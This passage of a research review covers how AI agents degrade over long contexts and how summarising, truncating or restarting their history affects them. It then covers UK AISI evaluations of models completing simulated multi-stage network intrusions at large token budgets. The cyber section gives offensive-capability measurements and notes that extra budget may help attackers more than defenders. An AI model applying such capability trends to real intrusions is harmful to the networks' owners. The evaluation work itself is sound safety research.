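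Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a similar gap at a larger scale. The company claims its model scores 92.6% at four million tokens on RULER, which has mostly retrieval-style tasks, but 68% on LongBench v2, which tests reasoning over long documents. LongBench v2 is difficult at any length, so length explains only part of the gap.

### Why accuracy falls

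Researchers have proposed four explanations for why models use long contexts poorly: the position of the relevant information, distraction by similar text, length itself, and a shortage of long texts in training. They have tested some of these much more thoroughly than others.

*Lost in the Middle* gives direct evidence that the answer's position matters, because it moved the answer and changed nothing else. The cause is less clear. *The Cognitive Divergence* attributes the effect to a common method of encoding position that weakens attention between tokens as they get further apart. This would explain why models use distant text poorly, but they did well when the answer was at the start, the point furthest from a question at the end. The evidence also comes from 2023 models, and the newest models score so high on MRCR that a large position effect is unlikely on that kind of question.

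The case for distraction starts from the fact that attention weights add up to one, so any other token with a high score takes weight away from the answer. If the token with the answer has score s* and the others have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the answer's share is

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Suppose every irrelevant token has an attention score 10 lower than the answer's. With a thousand such tokens, the answer keeps 96% of the attention. With 32,000 it keeps 41%, and with a million only 2%. Three near-copies that score as high as the answer would cut its share to 25% or less in a text of any length, so many irrelevant tokens can do as much harm as a few near-copies. A model can compensate for length by scoring irrelevant text lower. A gap of about 14 would leave the answer with half of the attention at a million tokens. Real models have many layers and heads, so this is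 only a sketch, but it explains why better training might remove the effect of neutral filler more easily than the effect of near-copies.

Liu tested this on five small open models. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and Liu filled the remaining space either with neutral material (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or with more sentences about secret codes. The text length and the position of the answer were the same with both kinds of filler. With neutral filler, one of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was at least 96% accurate up to 32,000 tokens. With competing sentences, its accuracy was 11% to 21% at 8,000 tokens and above. The share of attention on the answer explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, while length explained at most 8%.

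The result is less general than the paper's title suggests. The keys were drawn at random from 51 nouns, so some of the competing sentences gave a different code for the same river, and these contradictions caused almost all the damage. In texts without one, accuracy was 97% to 100%. If a text gives two codes for the river and doesn't mark either as correct, even a perfect reader can only guess. Liu measures loss as the natural logarithm of the factor by which the probability of the right answer falls. With one contradiction, a perfect reader would lose ln 2, or about 0.69, and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 1.37 at 2,048 tokens. With three contradictions, the figures are 1.39 and 2.48. The ambiguity therefore accounts for roughly half of the loss, and the model's own errors for the rest. Sentences of the same form about other nouns did almost no harm in the short texts where Liu could separate the two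 effects, but their effect in longer texts has not been measured.

Better evidence for an agent comes from earlier work that Liu cites, which changes the value of a key several times and asks the model for the latest one. That question has a right answer, but accuracy still fell towards zero as the updates accumulated. Other studies that Liu cites held length fixed and found that passages competing with the answer did much more harm than unrelated ones. So distraction has good experimental support, and its effects are strongest when the text contradicts itself or contains outdated versions of the same fact.

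*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) separates length from workload in another way. The models had to handle many separate items in one prompt, and the researchers padded each item so that the prompt more than doubled in length. Success stayed about the same for a given number of items, and it depended much more on the number of items than on the number of tokens.

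Liu tested the claim that length alone hurts accuracy by repeating the experiment of Du and colleagues on a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Two models again lost 11 to 18 points with 30,000 hidden tokens. But in a control on the river task, hiding the neutral filler lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. The likely reason is that hidden text leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which models never encounter in training. If so, the original experiment measured the harm from an unusual input, not from length.

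That leaves the question open for reasoning. On the exam, 4,096 tokens of visible blank space lowered one model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text of the same length lowered it by less than two points. Liu did not run the exam with more than 4,096 tokens of visible filler. The models were also very small by current standards, with at most 3 billion parameters in the retrieval tests. Liu observed attention without changing it, so the link between attention and errors is a correlation.

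Nobody seems to have directly tested one of Anthropic's explanations, the shortage of long training texts. It is plausible and loosely fits two observations. Models did badly with a gap in position numbers that training had not prepared them for, and scores at a million tokens have risen between generations without a larger window. But developers change the architecture, training data and training methods together, and seldom disclose which change mattered. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on different amounts of long text, which is expensive.

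### When the context is the agent's own history

In a single-question test, someone else wrote the context, the relevant part of it is true, and the model answers once. After three days of work, by contrast, the payroll agent's window mostly contains its own reasoning, the output of failed tests, and old copies of files that it has since changed. Many of these entries concern the same function and contradict each other. A high MRCR score is some evidence that a model can cope with this, because the agent also has to tell similar entries apart. But in MRCR all eight poems are equally valid, and the question specifies which one to reproduce, whereas the payroll agent has to work out which of its five accounts of the holiday rule is still correct.

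Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *CORVUS*, examined such histories in coding agents. When an agent opens a file, the harness usually adds a copy to the history and does not update it when the agent edits the file. With Claude Sonnet 4, 26% of file reads (834 of 3,207) added another copy of a file that the agent had already read. Agents also tried to replace text that no longer existed. The researchers built a harness that keeps one current copy of each file, which cut the input per task by 9% to 50% while the share of tasks solved stayed about the same. Outdated copies therefore wasted computing, but the agents seem to have recovered from the errors these copies caused. Recovery is easier in programming tasks like these because a failed edit produces a clear error message.

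In a single-question test, the researchers also tell the model what to look for. The payroll agent, by contrast, has to remember the branch with the unusual contract while it edits an unrelated file. A model could answer every question about that branch correctly and still never recall it unprompted.

In most tests, the answer is also always somewhere in the text. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) included questions about things that the documents never mention. As the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median loss of accuracy across 26 models was 10.4 points, and most models invented answers more often. GLM 4.5 Air's rate of invented answers rose from 3.4% to 12.4%. The models tested were not the strongest of 2026, and one showed no loss. But an agent constantly faces questions of this kind, such as whether it has already tested a file, and it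 can record an invented "yes" in its notes.

Needle tests also can't measure whether a model quits too early, because it only has to answer one question. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) studied four flagship models on long search tasks and found that they gave up, or offered an uncertain wrong answer, long before the window was full. A model may do this even if it remembers everything it has read.

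A single answer also shows little about how a model would do over a long chain of them. If each of 100 steps depended on one lookup with Astra's 96.3% success rate, and errors were independent and never repaired, the agent would complete all 100 steps about 2% of the time. The real odds should be much better, because most lookups are far easier than telling eight near-copies apart in up to a million tokens. But an agent with a nearly perfect score could still fail often over a campaign.

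Some newer tests come closer to an agent's situation. *LOCA-bench* (2026) gives agents tasks in simulated environments and varies how much there is to read about the environment, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. *ProgramDistill* (2026) gives coding agents chains of repairs that depend on one another, and the agents do worse as the chains get longer. Longer chains also produce longer contexts, but at least in this setting, the number of dependent steps hurts agents in a way that context length can't account for. Most of the growth in context came by the fourth repair, while scores kept falling after that. Among runs with similar context lengths, longer chains still had lower scores.

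It is unclear how much a history of failed attempts harms a model's later work. The history might lead the model to repeat its failures, as GPT-4 did in METR's tests, or it might help the model avoid them. Runs with many failures also usually involve difficult tasks, so comparing long and short histories can't separate the effect of the failures from the difficulty of the task. A cleaner experiment would give a model the same half-finished task twice, once with the full history and once with a short, correct summary of the task's current state.

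## Experiments on agents that summarise, take notes or start afresh

Several experiments from 2026 come close to this design. They interrupt an agent partway through a task in office software, coding or web search, shorten or delete its history, and measure how well it carries on. Unlike the ideal version, they mostly use summaries written by models, which can contain errors. Agents with a shorter history do much worse than those with the full one in some experiments and better in others.

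### Ways to continue with less history

Compaction begins when the space left in the context window falls below a threshold. The harness prompts a model, usually the one doing the task, to write a summary. It then builds a new context from the original instructions, the summary and often the last few steps word for word. For example, *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) normally keeps the last two steps.

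On a long task, the model summarises repeatedly, writing each new summary from the previous one and the steps since then. As *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out, each summary is the agent's only record of the steps it replaced. If the payroll agent's first summary omits the branch with the unusual contract, later summaries will omit it too, unless the agent comes across the contract again. A summary can also introduce errors, for instance by presenting a guess as a fact.

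A summary is hard to judge at the time the model writes it. *FoldAct* (2025) distinguishes summaries from an agent's other actions because a summary determines what the agent sees from then on. According to *RECAP* (2026), a summary's effect depends on many later actions and perhaps on further summaries, so the final result is weak evidence of which summary helped or hurt.

Truncation is simpler. The harness deletes the oldest steps and keeps the most recent ones unchanged. The model doesn't have to write any extra text, but the agent loses the record of its early decisions and the reasons for them.

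A harness can also remove only old tool results. In coding and search, most of the history consists of files and web pages that the agent has opened. The harness replaces the older ones with a short marker and keeps the agent's own reasoning and requests. The payroll agent would still see that it had opened a file and what it had concluded, but it would lose any of the file's contents that it hadn't written down.

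An agent's external memory includes the notes it writes for itself and the by-products of its work. Corrected payroll code, for example, is a record of the corrections. To use a file, the agent has to know that it exists and decide to read it, and the contents may be out of date by then.

A main agent can give part of its work to a sub-agent, which has its own context window, and see only the sub-agent's report. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) describes a version with a single agent. The agent branches off to do a subtask, and the harness then folds the whole branch into a short summary. Both methods keep the main context short but lose any detail that seemed unimportant when the subtask ended. A main agent also has to tell its sub-agents what they need to know. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais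 (2026) conclude that the overhead of coordination frequently cancels the benefit of using several agents, often because instructions are ambiguous or agents work at cross purposes.

A fresh start discards the history and keeps only the task and any files the agent has left behind. This loses the most information, but it also removes wrong ideas. In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) use fresh starts on search tasks when a run has become very long without producing an answer, keeping only the agent's standing instructions and the question. They reason that continuing could entrench a mistaken line of search.

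### What agents do just after a summary

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the ideal experiment. It uses AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated applications by sending them requests. The applications keep their data, so an agent that has forgotten something can look it up again. This makes it possible to separate the loss of facts from other kinds of harm.

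The first experiment used one model, MiniMax-M3, as both agent and summariser on 147 tasks. Success fell as the agent was allowed to keep fewer tokens. At 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, truncation did as well as summaries or slightly better. Summaries were clearly better only at the tightest budget, where the agent solved 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% with truncation.

The ranking of summarising and truncation varies between experiments. On 168 separate test tasks with a window of about 4,000 tokens, the same model solved 71.4% with a standard summary, 63.7% with truncation and 85.7% with its full history. With a different model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, truncation did better than summarising, at 58.3% against 46.1%. Both methods did worse than the full history in all these comparisons, so the evidence that they reduce performance is stronger than the evidence for which is better.

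Summaries also made results less predictable. With its full history, MiniMax-M3 solved 77.4% of the test tasks in both attempts and 94.0% in at least one. With standard summaries, it solved 59.5% in both and 83.3% in at least one. The share of tasks it solved in only one attempt therefore rose from about 17% to 24%.

To see what went wrong, Min and colleagues took 590 points at which the harness had compacted the history, restored the applications to their state at that moment, and let the agent continue for up to five actions. In some continuations the agent still had the recent steps word for word, and in others it had the new summary. Across 4,640 continuations, the agent took more actions that the application rejected with an error when it had the summary, about 11 more per hundred continuations at the first action. Repeated actions rose by only 3 per hundred at the first action, but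 by more at the second. Both effects persisted through all five actions. A plausible explanation is that the agent first makes errors because the summary left something unclear, and then spends steps working it out again.

Missing facts cannot fully explain this, because the agent could fetch them again and because truncation deletes more of them. At the last decision before the end of a task, with a budget of 2,000 tokens, agents with a summary ended the task in 44.6% of samples, compared with 77.2% after truncation and 66.6% with the full history. Agents with a summary more often kept working on a finished task.

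Min and colleagues explain this as the agent losing track of its progress. An ordered history shows what the agent has done, what it was doing last and whether anything remains. A summary turns that sequence into a description, which may contain all the right facts and still leave the agent unsure how far it has got. In the payroll example, a summary might record that the agent corrected the holiday rule and ran the tests, but not whether it ran them before or after its last correction.

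Another measurement supports part of this account. The researchers sampled 24 next actions at each decision and compared their distribution with the distribution when the agent had its full history, on a scale where 0 means identical. The difference was 0.149 when the agent kept the latest steps word for word, 0.233 when a summary replaced them and 0.289 when the harness left them out. By this measure, the summary preserved only about two fifths of the latest steps' influence on the agent's next action.

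The experiment does not show why that influence weakens. The summary may omit something, misstate progress, or contain the right information in a form the agent uses badly, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully separate these causes. The agents' context windows were also tiny by current standards, so they compacted their context far more often than an agent with a million-token window would. Counting blocked and repeated actions also misses silent errors, such as a false belief that leads to no error message.

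Better instructions for writing summaries recovered some of the lost performance. The researchers generated three summaries at each of 12 compaction points and scored them by how many extra blocked or repeated actions followed. They then showed a model the best and worst summary from each point and had it rewrite the instructions. On the test tasks, the new instructions raised MiniMax-M3's success rate from 71.4% to 77.1%, recovering two fifths of the loss. Kimi-K2.7-Code reached 84.5%, slightly above the 82.7% it scored with its full history. On the hardest tasks, both models still did worse than with their full history. These are early results on one benchmark, but they suggest that part of what looks like a limit of the model comes from the summary instructions in the harness.

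### Number of steps or length of text

If agents do worse with shorter histories, length may not have been the main problem. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argues that agents fail because they take many steps that depend on earlier ones, and that the amount of text they read matters much less. The study covers 10,664 runs of nine models on four artificial tasks whose answers a program can check exactly. Three of the tasks are keeping account balances through a series of operations, following one variable through a series of assignments, and applying a series of edits to a short string. In the fourth, the only one that requires tools, the model follows a hidden chain of links and learns the next link only by requesting it.

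For the first three tasks, Mittal varied how the model received its instructions. In the natural version, the model received one instruction per turn and kept the full history. In the compressed version, it received the same instructions over the same number of turns, but kept only a carried-over state and the most recent turns. In the padded version, it received all the instructions in a single message.

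Mittal then measured how quickly the odds of success fell as the number of operations rose from 2 to 32. The slope per doubling, in logits (the natural logarithm of the odds), was −0.44 for the natural version, −0.69 for the compressed one and −0.40 for the padded one. Over four doublings, the odds fall to about a sixth of their starting value in the natural version and about a sixteenth in the compressed one. The padded version began lower but declined at nearly the same rate as the natural one.

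Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline, and warns that cutting the context to save money is likely to backfire. The warning is reasonable for tasks like these, in which every earlier operation affects the answer. The conclusion about the number of steps is less well supported, because even the full history held at most 32 short operations, presumably no more than a few thousand tokens, far below the lengths at which the tests of long contexts found large losses. The compressed version also removed text that the task needed, which is a different situation from that of an agent whose window is full of old web pages. *ProgramDistill* gives better evidence that dependent steps themselves cause trouble, because its repair chains are closer to real work and its contexts are longer.

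The study also measured accuracy at each step, which averaged 61% across models and tasks. In long runs, accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, and models rarely recovered after their first error. Mittal takes this to mean that the risk of failure rises during a run. But some of the fall may come from how the tasks work. If the model gets one account balance wrong, later balances that depend on it will also be wrong, even if every later calculation is correct.

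On the hidden chain, seven of the nine models solved every two-link case (eight, according to the paper's text, were at or near the ceiling), and none solved more than a third of the 16-link cases. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at two and four links, 87% of the time at eight and 13% at sixteen. With a constant chance of failure at each link, its success rate at sixteen links would be 87% squared, or about 76%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 67% at eight links and 27% at sixteen, where the same calculation gives 45%. So the success rates of the strongest models in the study fell faster than a constant error rate would predict. Some other results look like noise. For example, Qwen2.5-7B did better at sixteen links than at four. All the scores are close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts for each.

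Mittal's projections for longer tasks do not follow from the paper's figures. Mittal reports applying the compounding formula to the mean reliability of 0.61 and getting a success rate of 0.42 at 8 steps and 0.24 at 100. But 0.61 compounded over 8 steps is about 0.02, and over 100 steps it is effectively zero. Reaching the reported rates would take a reliability of about 0.90 at 8 steps and about 0.986 at 100. Mittal may have made a separate projection for each model and task and then averaged them, in which case a few nearly perfect combinations would account for most of the result at 100 steps. Either way, the projections are not a good guide to what agents achieve over long tasks.

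The models are also old, nearly all released in 2024, and some are very small. Mittal's average reliability of 0.61 clearly does not describe current agents. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to carry out tasks on a Linux command line. It solved 64.0% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, taking 94 steps per task on average. If every step had to succeed, that would imply a reliability of about 0.995. The true figure is probably lower, because the agent could repair some errors and because its successful runs were likely shorter than its failures, some of which went on for hundreds of steps.

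### Cases where a long history does the harm

*Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) reports that agents doing tasks on websites succeeded 40–50% of the time, and that inserting unrelated activity into their history cut this to below 10% in the worst cases. Many agents got stuck in loops even when their instructions told them to recognise loops and try something else. In the most extreme case, an agent lost track of its original task and treated the last piece of inserted activity as the task it had completed.

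The cause of the drop is less clear. Albayaydh and colleagues attribute it mainly to agents losing sight of the goal, rather than to outright failure to find information. The study itself links the drop to having to retrieve information from earlier in the history, and its breakdown of error types shows no clear trend with length. A retrieval-based method improved results for three models at 150,000 tokens, which fits the study's own explanation somewhat better. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, so newer ones may cope better with unrelated text. The test also differs from a single long project, where old material is more often out of date than unrelated.

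Nong and colleagues found that removing old search results from an agent's context could help. They trained a small model (9 billion parameters) to answer hard questions using a search engine so sensitive to wording that the agent often had to try many phrasings. The harness kept the last five results in full, replaced older ones with a marker, and left the agent's reasoning and requests in place. For comparison, they trained a version that kept every result in the same 128,000-token window. The table gives the share of questions each version answered correctly on three search benchmarks.

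| Version | XBench | WebWalkerQA | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.1% | 32.0% | 36.4% |
| Trained, all results kept | 49.6% | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| Trained, old results dropped | 59.8% | 35.9% | 38.5% |

The version that kept everything ended up slightly worse than the starting model. Dropping old results made the training work, at least in this set-up. The resulting agent used its tools 55 times per question, compared with 30, and its final context was less than half as long on average.

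Dropping results did not remove the need for a large window. A version trained with the same dropping rule but a window of 64,000 tokens scored 22.8% on XBench and gave a usable answer only two thirds of the time. The agent also lost evidence in longer runs. In 55 runs the dropped results contained evidence for the answer, and in 44 of them the agent had already written that evidence into its reasoning. The other 11 runs, where the evidence was lost, all had more than 40 tool calls. They made up about a third of the runs above that length, and a long intrusion would use far more than 40 calls.

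*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* reports similar gains from folding away finished subtasks. In the developers' own comparisons on a coding test and a research test, agents trained to do this matched or beat agents with larger context windows and were more stable than agents that relied on ordinary summaries. The results are only indirect evidence about sub-agents, because a single model did all the work and so avoided most coordination problems.

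### Why the results conflict

Mittal's compressed version removed part of a chain of operations that the model needed, while Nong and colleagues removed old search results, which are long and often useless, and kept the reasoning. An agent also loses less if its progress exists outside the history, and one study measured this directly.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, took 200 tasks (79 web searches, 96 software repairs and 25 office tasks) that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They cut each successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had twelve recent models summarise the history to a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from each summary. It succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, 68.5% with the best summariser (Claude Opus 5) and 46.0% with the worst. Across the twelve summarisers, it averaged about 74% on software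 repairs, 43% on searches and 32% on office tasks.

The fall from 100% to 56.7% overstates the harm that summaries do. After the cut, the agent could take only as many actions as the original run had used, so it failed if it needed one more to recheck something. It would sometimes have failed with the full history too, since a second attempt rarely takes the same number of actions. The histories were also too short for any practical harness to compact. Whole software repairs averaged 8,800 tokens, and at the earliest cut the summariser had to fit about 2,300 tokens into roughly 230.

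The comparisons within the study are more informative. For software repairs, Chen and colleagues also tried restarting the agent without its history or a summary, using either the partly repaired files or the original ones.

| Where the run was cut | Search, with summary | Repair, with summary | Repair, saved files only | Repair, original files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter through | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
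| Halfway | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| Three quarters through | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

At the latest cut, an agent that remembered nothing but had the partly repaired files succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 16% for an agent that had to start over (presumably with the same small number of actions left). Most of the progress was in the files, and adding a summary raised success by another 14 points. At the earliest cut, the summary did not help. In a search, by contrast, the agent's findings exist only in its history, so a summary can lose more when the cut comes later.

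In an intrusion, the access an agent has gained stays on the network until someone removes it, but the agent's conclusions about the network exist only in its history or notes. Saved files are an easy case for external memory because a program can test them. Notes about things the agent cannot easily check may work less well, and they have much less experimental support.

Different summary errors were associated with different kinds of failure. When a summary left out something critical, a failed run was 18 percentage points more likely to include repeated work. Summaries presented a guess as settled in 57% of the runs that stopped too early and 46% of those that used up their actions. These comparisons are among failed runs, so they don't prove that the summary errors caused the failures, but they are consistent with Min and colleagues' observation that agents with a summary repeated actions.

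The timing and frequency of compaction also matter. Cutting late helped in coding but hurt in search, so compaction does not always get harder as a history grows. Min and colleagues found that as the budget shrank, performance fell more on tasks that normally take more steps, as one would expect if errors pass from one summary into the next. Most experiments test very few summaries in a row. Chen and colleagues used one, and the coding agents of Li and colleagues averaged about one per run, with a maximum of three. A campaign of 5,000 steps, at 2,000 tokens per step, would fill a million-token window ten times.

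A faulty harness can produce the same symptoms as a weak model. In one of the training campaigns for *T1*, the harness requested a summary length that did not fit the context budget, and 98.3% of the attempts to write a full summary failed. The harness then kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents redid finished work, the average run grew from 22 steps to 30, and more runs hit their time limit. The failure rate reflects a configuration mistake and does not measure how well models summarise. Because the runs carried on and still produced scores, someone could easily mistake the fault for forgetfulness in the model. Yang and colleagues warn that a growing number of steps can mean useful extra work, pointless repetition or lost context, and recommend checking what the agent still knows after each summary.

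The remaining difference is whether the model is trained to manage its context. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* compares eight methods, four of which require such training. Li and colleagues ran the cleanest test of whether this training matters. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that leads to solved tasks, to train two open models on coding, once without compaction and once with it. The training with compaction also rewarded the summaries written during successful runs. The table shows the share of 200 software repairs that each version solved. Without compaction, a run stopped when its window of 64,000 or 80,000 tokens was full.

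| Model | Training | No compaction in the test | Compaction in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | None added | 47.3% | 50.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Without compaction | 52.5% | 48.2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | With compaction | — | 56.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | None added | 57.8% | 59.8% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Without compaction | 58.3% | 62.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | With compaction | — | 66.4% |

Adding compaction only at test time helped GLM-4.5-Air but hurt GLM-4.7-Flash once that model had learned to work without it. Scores varied by up to 2.7 points between repeated evaluations, so some of the smaller gaps may be noise. Both models did best when trained with compaction, and the same was true on a second benchmark.

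A model seems to do best with the kind of history it trained on, so keeping the full history is not always best, even when it fits. When Li and colleagues gave the compaction-trained GLM-4.5-Air a 160,000-token window and let it keep its full history, it solved 61.8% of the repairs. It solved 66.4% with summaries and a window half that size. A version trained on the longer window without compaction solved 64.0% in that window.

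An agent's score also depends on which model writes its summaries. When researchers changed only that model, the same agent's score ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. The summaries became longer and more detailed when training rewarded them, and shorter when it did not.

These gains may not carry over to other kinds of task. The same method was used to train GLM-5.2, a much larger open model. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GLM-5.2 came ninth of the twelve summarisers, about average on software repairs but well below average on searches. The test put GLM-5.2 at a disadvantage, because a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, had to continue from its summaries, whereas the training had taught models to write summaries for themselves. But intrusions, like searches, are not coding tasks. An attacker who uses a model as supplied depends on whether its developer trained it to work from summaries, and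 on whether that skill extends to tasks the developer had no reason to train for.

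## Cyber tests run at different token budgets

The experiments on summaries and notes used fairly short tasks, and none involved breaking into a computer system. Evidence about whole attacks comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its researchers give agents the same cyber tasks with far larger token budgets than testers usually allow, to see how many failures happen only because the test stopped too early.

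### How a budget test works

Testers usually cap the tokens, actions, time or money that an agent may use, which keeps tests affordable and scores comparable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that these caps used to make little difference, because many agents lost track of the task before extra tokens could help them. AISI found that this began to change around November 2025.

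A score at a small token budget is hard to interpret once agents can use a larger one. *CT0* (2026), a report on a model for cybersecurity, warns that a hacking score published without its budget "measures the budget as much as the model".

AISI therefore sets a very high cap and records how many tokens each run had used when it solved the task. The success rate at any smaller budget is the share of runs that had succeeded by then:

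S(t) = runs that succeeded within t tokens / all runs

Evaluators can use one set of long runs, with the same model and tasks throughout, to calculate the score at one million tokens, ten million and so on. This assumes that an agent works the same way whatever its budget. An agent that knew it had only a million tokens might take more shortcuts, so its score at that budget could be somewhat higher than the one calculated from the long runs.

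A budget of 50 million tokens also allows less work than it seems to, because all re-reading counts toward it. But *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) points out that the context window limits how much an agent can re-read at once, so over a long run the total grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

AISI's technical paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough estimate of how many steps fit in a budget of 100 million tokens. The researchers compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens, and they describe the protocol of the cyber tests as nearly identical. If each summary takes 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the history averages 70,000 tokens, and the budget covers about 1,400 steps and 24 summaries. The sizes of the steps and summaries are assumptions, but they suggest that AISI's longest runs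 continued through many more summaries in a row than the one to three in most compaction experiments.

### Narrow tasks

AISI's "narrow" cyber tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, self-contained puzzles in which the agent must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. In the March experiment, AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular, a security company, ran its own tasks with up to 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or something similar, and both found that newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones.

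Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only with budgets above 10 million tokens, up to 50 million. That is about six tasks, if the set was close in size to the 71 that McFadyen and colleagues used. Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a little over five percentage points per doubling. At that rate, the next 25 points would take a budget of 1.25 billion tokens.

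McFadyen and colleagues analysed ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, with five runs per task. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, by a low threshold of at least one percentage point in success rate per tenfold increase in budget. Newer models did better mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. On cyber tasks they also used fewer output tokens.

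Budget mattered much less in some other fields. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, raising the cap from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. On a test of medical advice, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an independent study, found a similar contrast within cybersecurity. It used completed runs to calculate what the same agents would have scored with less money or fewer tokens. Success rose unevenly with budget on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, but extra spending did not meaningfully improve results on a set of exercises for defenders who investigate attacks. A large budget may therefore help an attacker more than a defender, at least on tests like these.

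Larger budgets also raise estimates of the time horizon. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the strongest models' 80% time horizon on narrow tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. For one recent model, it rises from 40 minutes to 4 hours. The trend of progress between models is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

The evidence for the 14-hour figure is limited. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, the longest narrow task took a human expert 12 hours. Unless AISI added longer tasks before making the later estimate, 14 hours is longer than any narrow task it tested. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and AISI had timed few people on them.

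The two-hour figure is also puzzling. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* lists GPT-5.5 among the models behind the estimates, but in May GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. A model can do that and still have a short horizon if it fails often enough on easier tasks. The two estimates may also have used different tasks or fitting methods, or the two hours may describe the average trend rather than any one model. Larger budgets raise success on the tasks themselves, so the direction of the effect is well supported, but the sevenfold increase in the horizon is much less certain.

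### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's cyber ranges test whether an agent can combine many skills, while narrow tasks mostly test one at a time. The Last Ones, one of these ranges, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to reach data in a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. It divides the attack into 32 steps, each of which takes an agent many actions. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes another range, Cooling Tower, as a seven-stage attack on a simulated industrial control system.

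The table shows how far models got in 2026. The April results for Claude models come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and AISI also published the May results. UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Kimi K3 score in the table comes from TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

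| Model | Result published | Finished The Last Ones | Average stages reached | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 | No |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | April | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | — | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | — | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | — | — |

The Claude runs in April each had a budget of 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. According to AISI, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million, so a test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have shown no model completing the attack. Older models gained little from larger budgets. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes AISI's chart of progress against tokens, in which GPT-4o's curve flattens early while those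 of the newest models climb steeply after the first million tokens.

Ten runs are too few to rank the models precisely. If two versions of a model each had a 45% chance of finishing the range, their completion counts over ten runs would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.5's count was 2 of 10 in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and 3 of 10 in AISI's May post. The newer Mythos Preview is probably stronger, since it also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

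The average also combines complete and incomplete runs. If the earlier Mythos Preview finished three of its ten runs and averaged 22 stages over all ten, the other seven averaged only about 18. It is not clear that more tokens would have taken them further. In April, AISI reported that the model was still making progress at 100 million tokens and would probably have continued beyond that. But McFadyen and colleagues analysed five runs of the newer version and found that its average had levelled off, high but short of all 32 stages. With five runs of 32 stages each, their definition of levelling off means that no run reached a new stage after 50 million tokens.

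The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because they concern different versions of the model and small numbers of runs. But in its May post, which covers the newer version, AISI still expects improvement beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. The paper's result is some evidence that the strongest model would not improve beyond that budget, and that its unsuccessful runs had a different problem.

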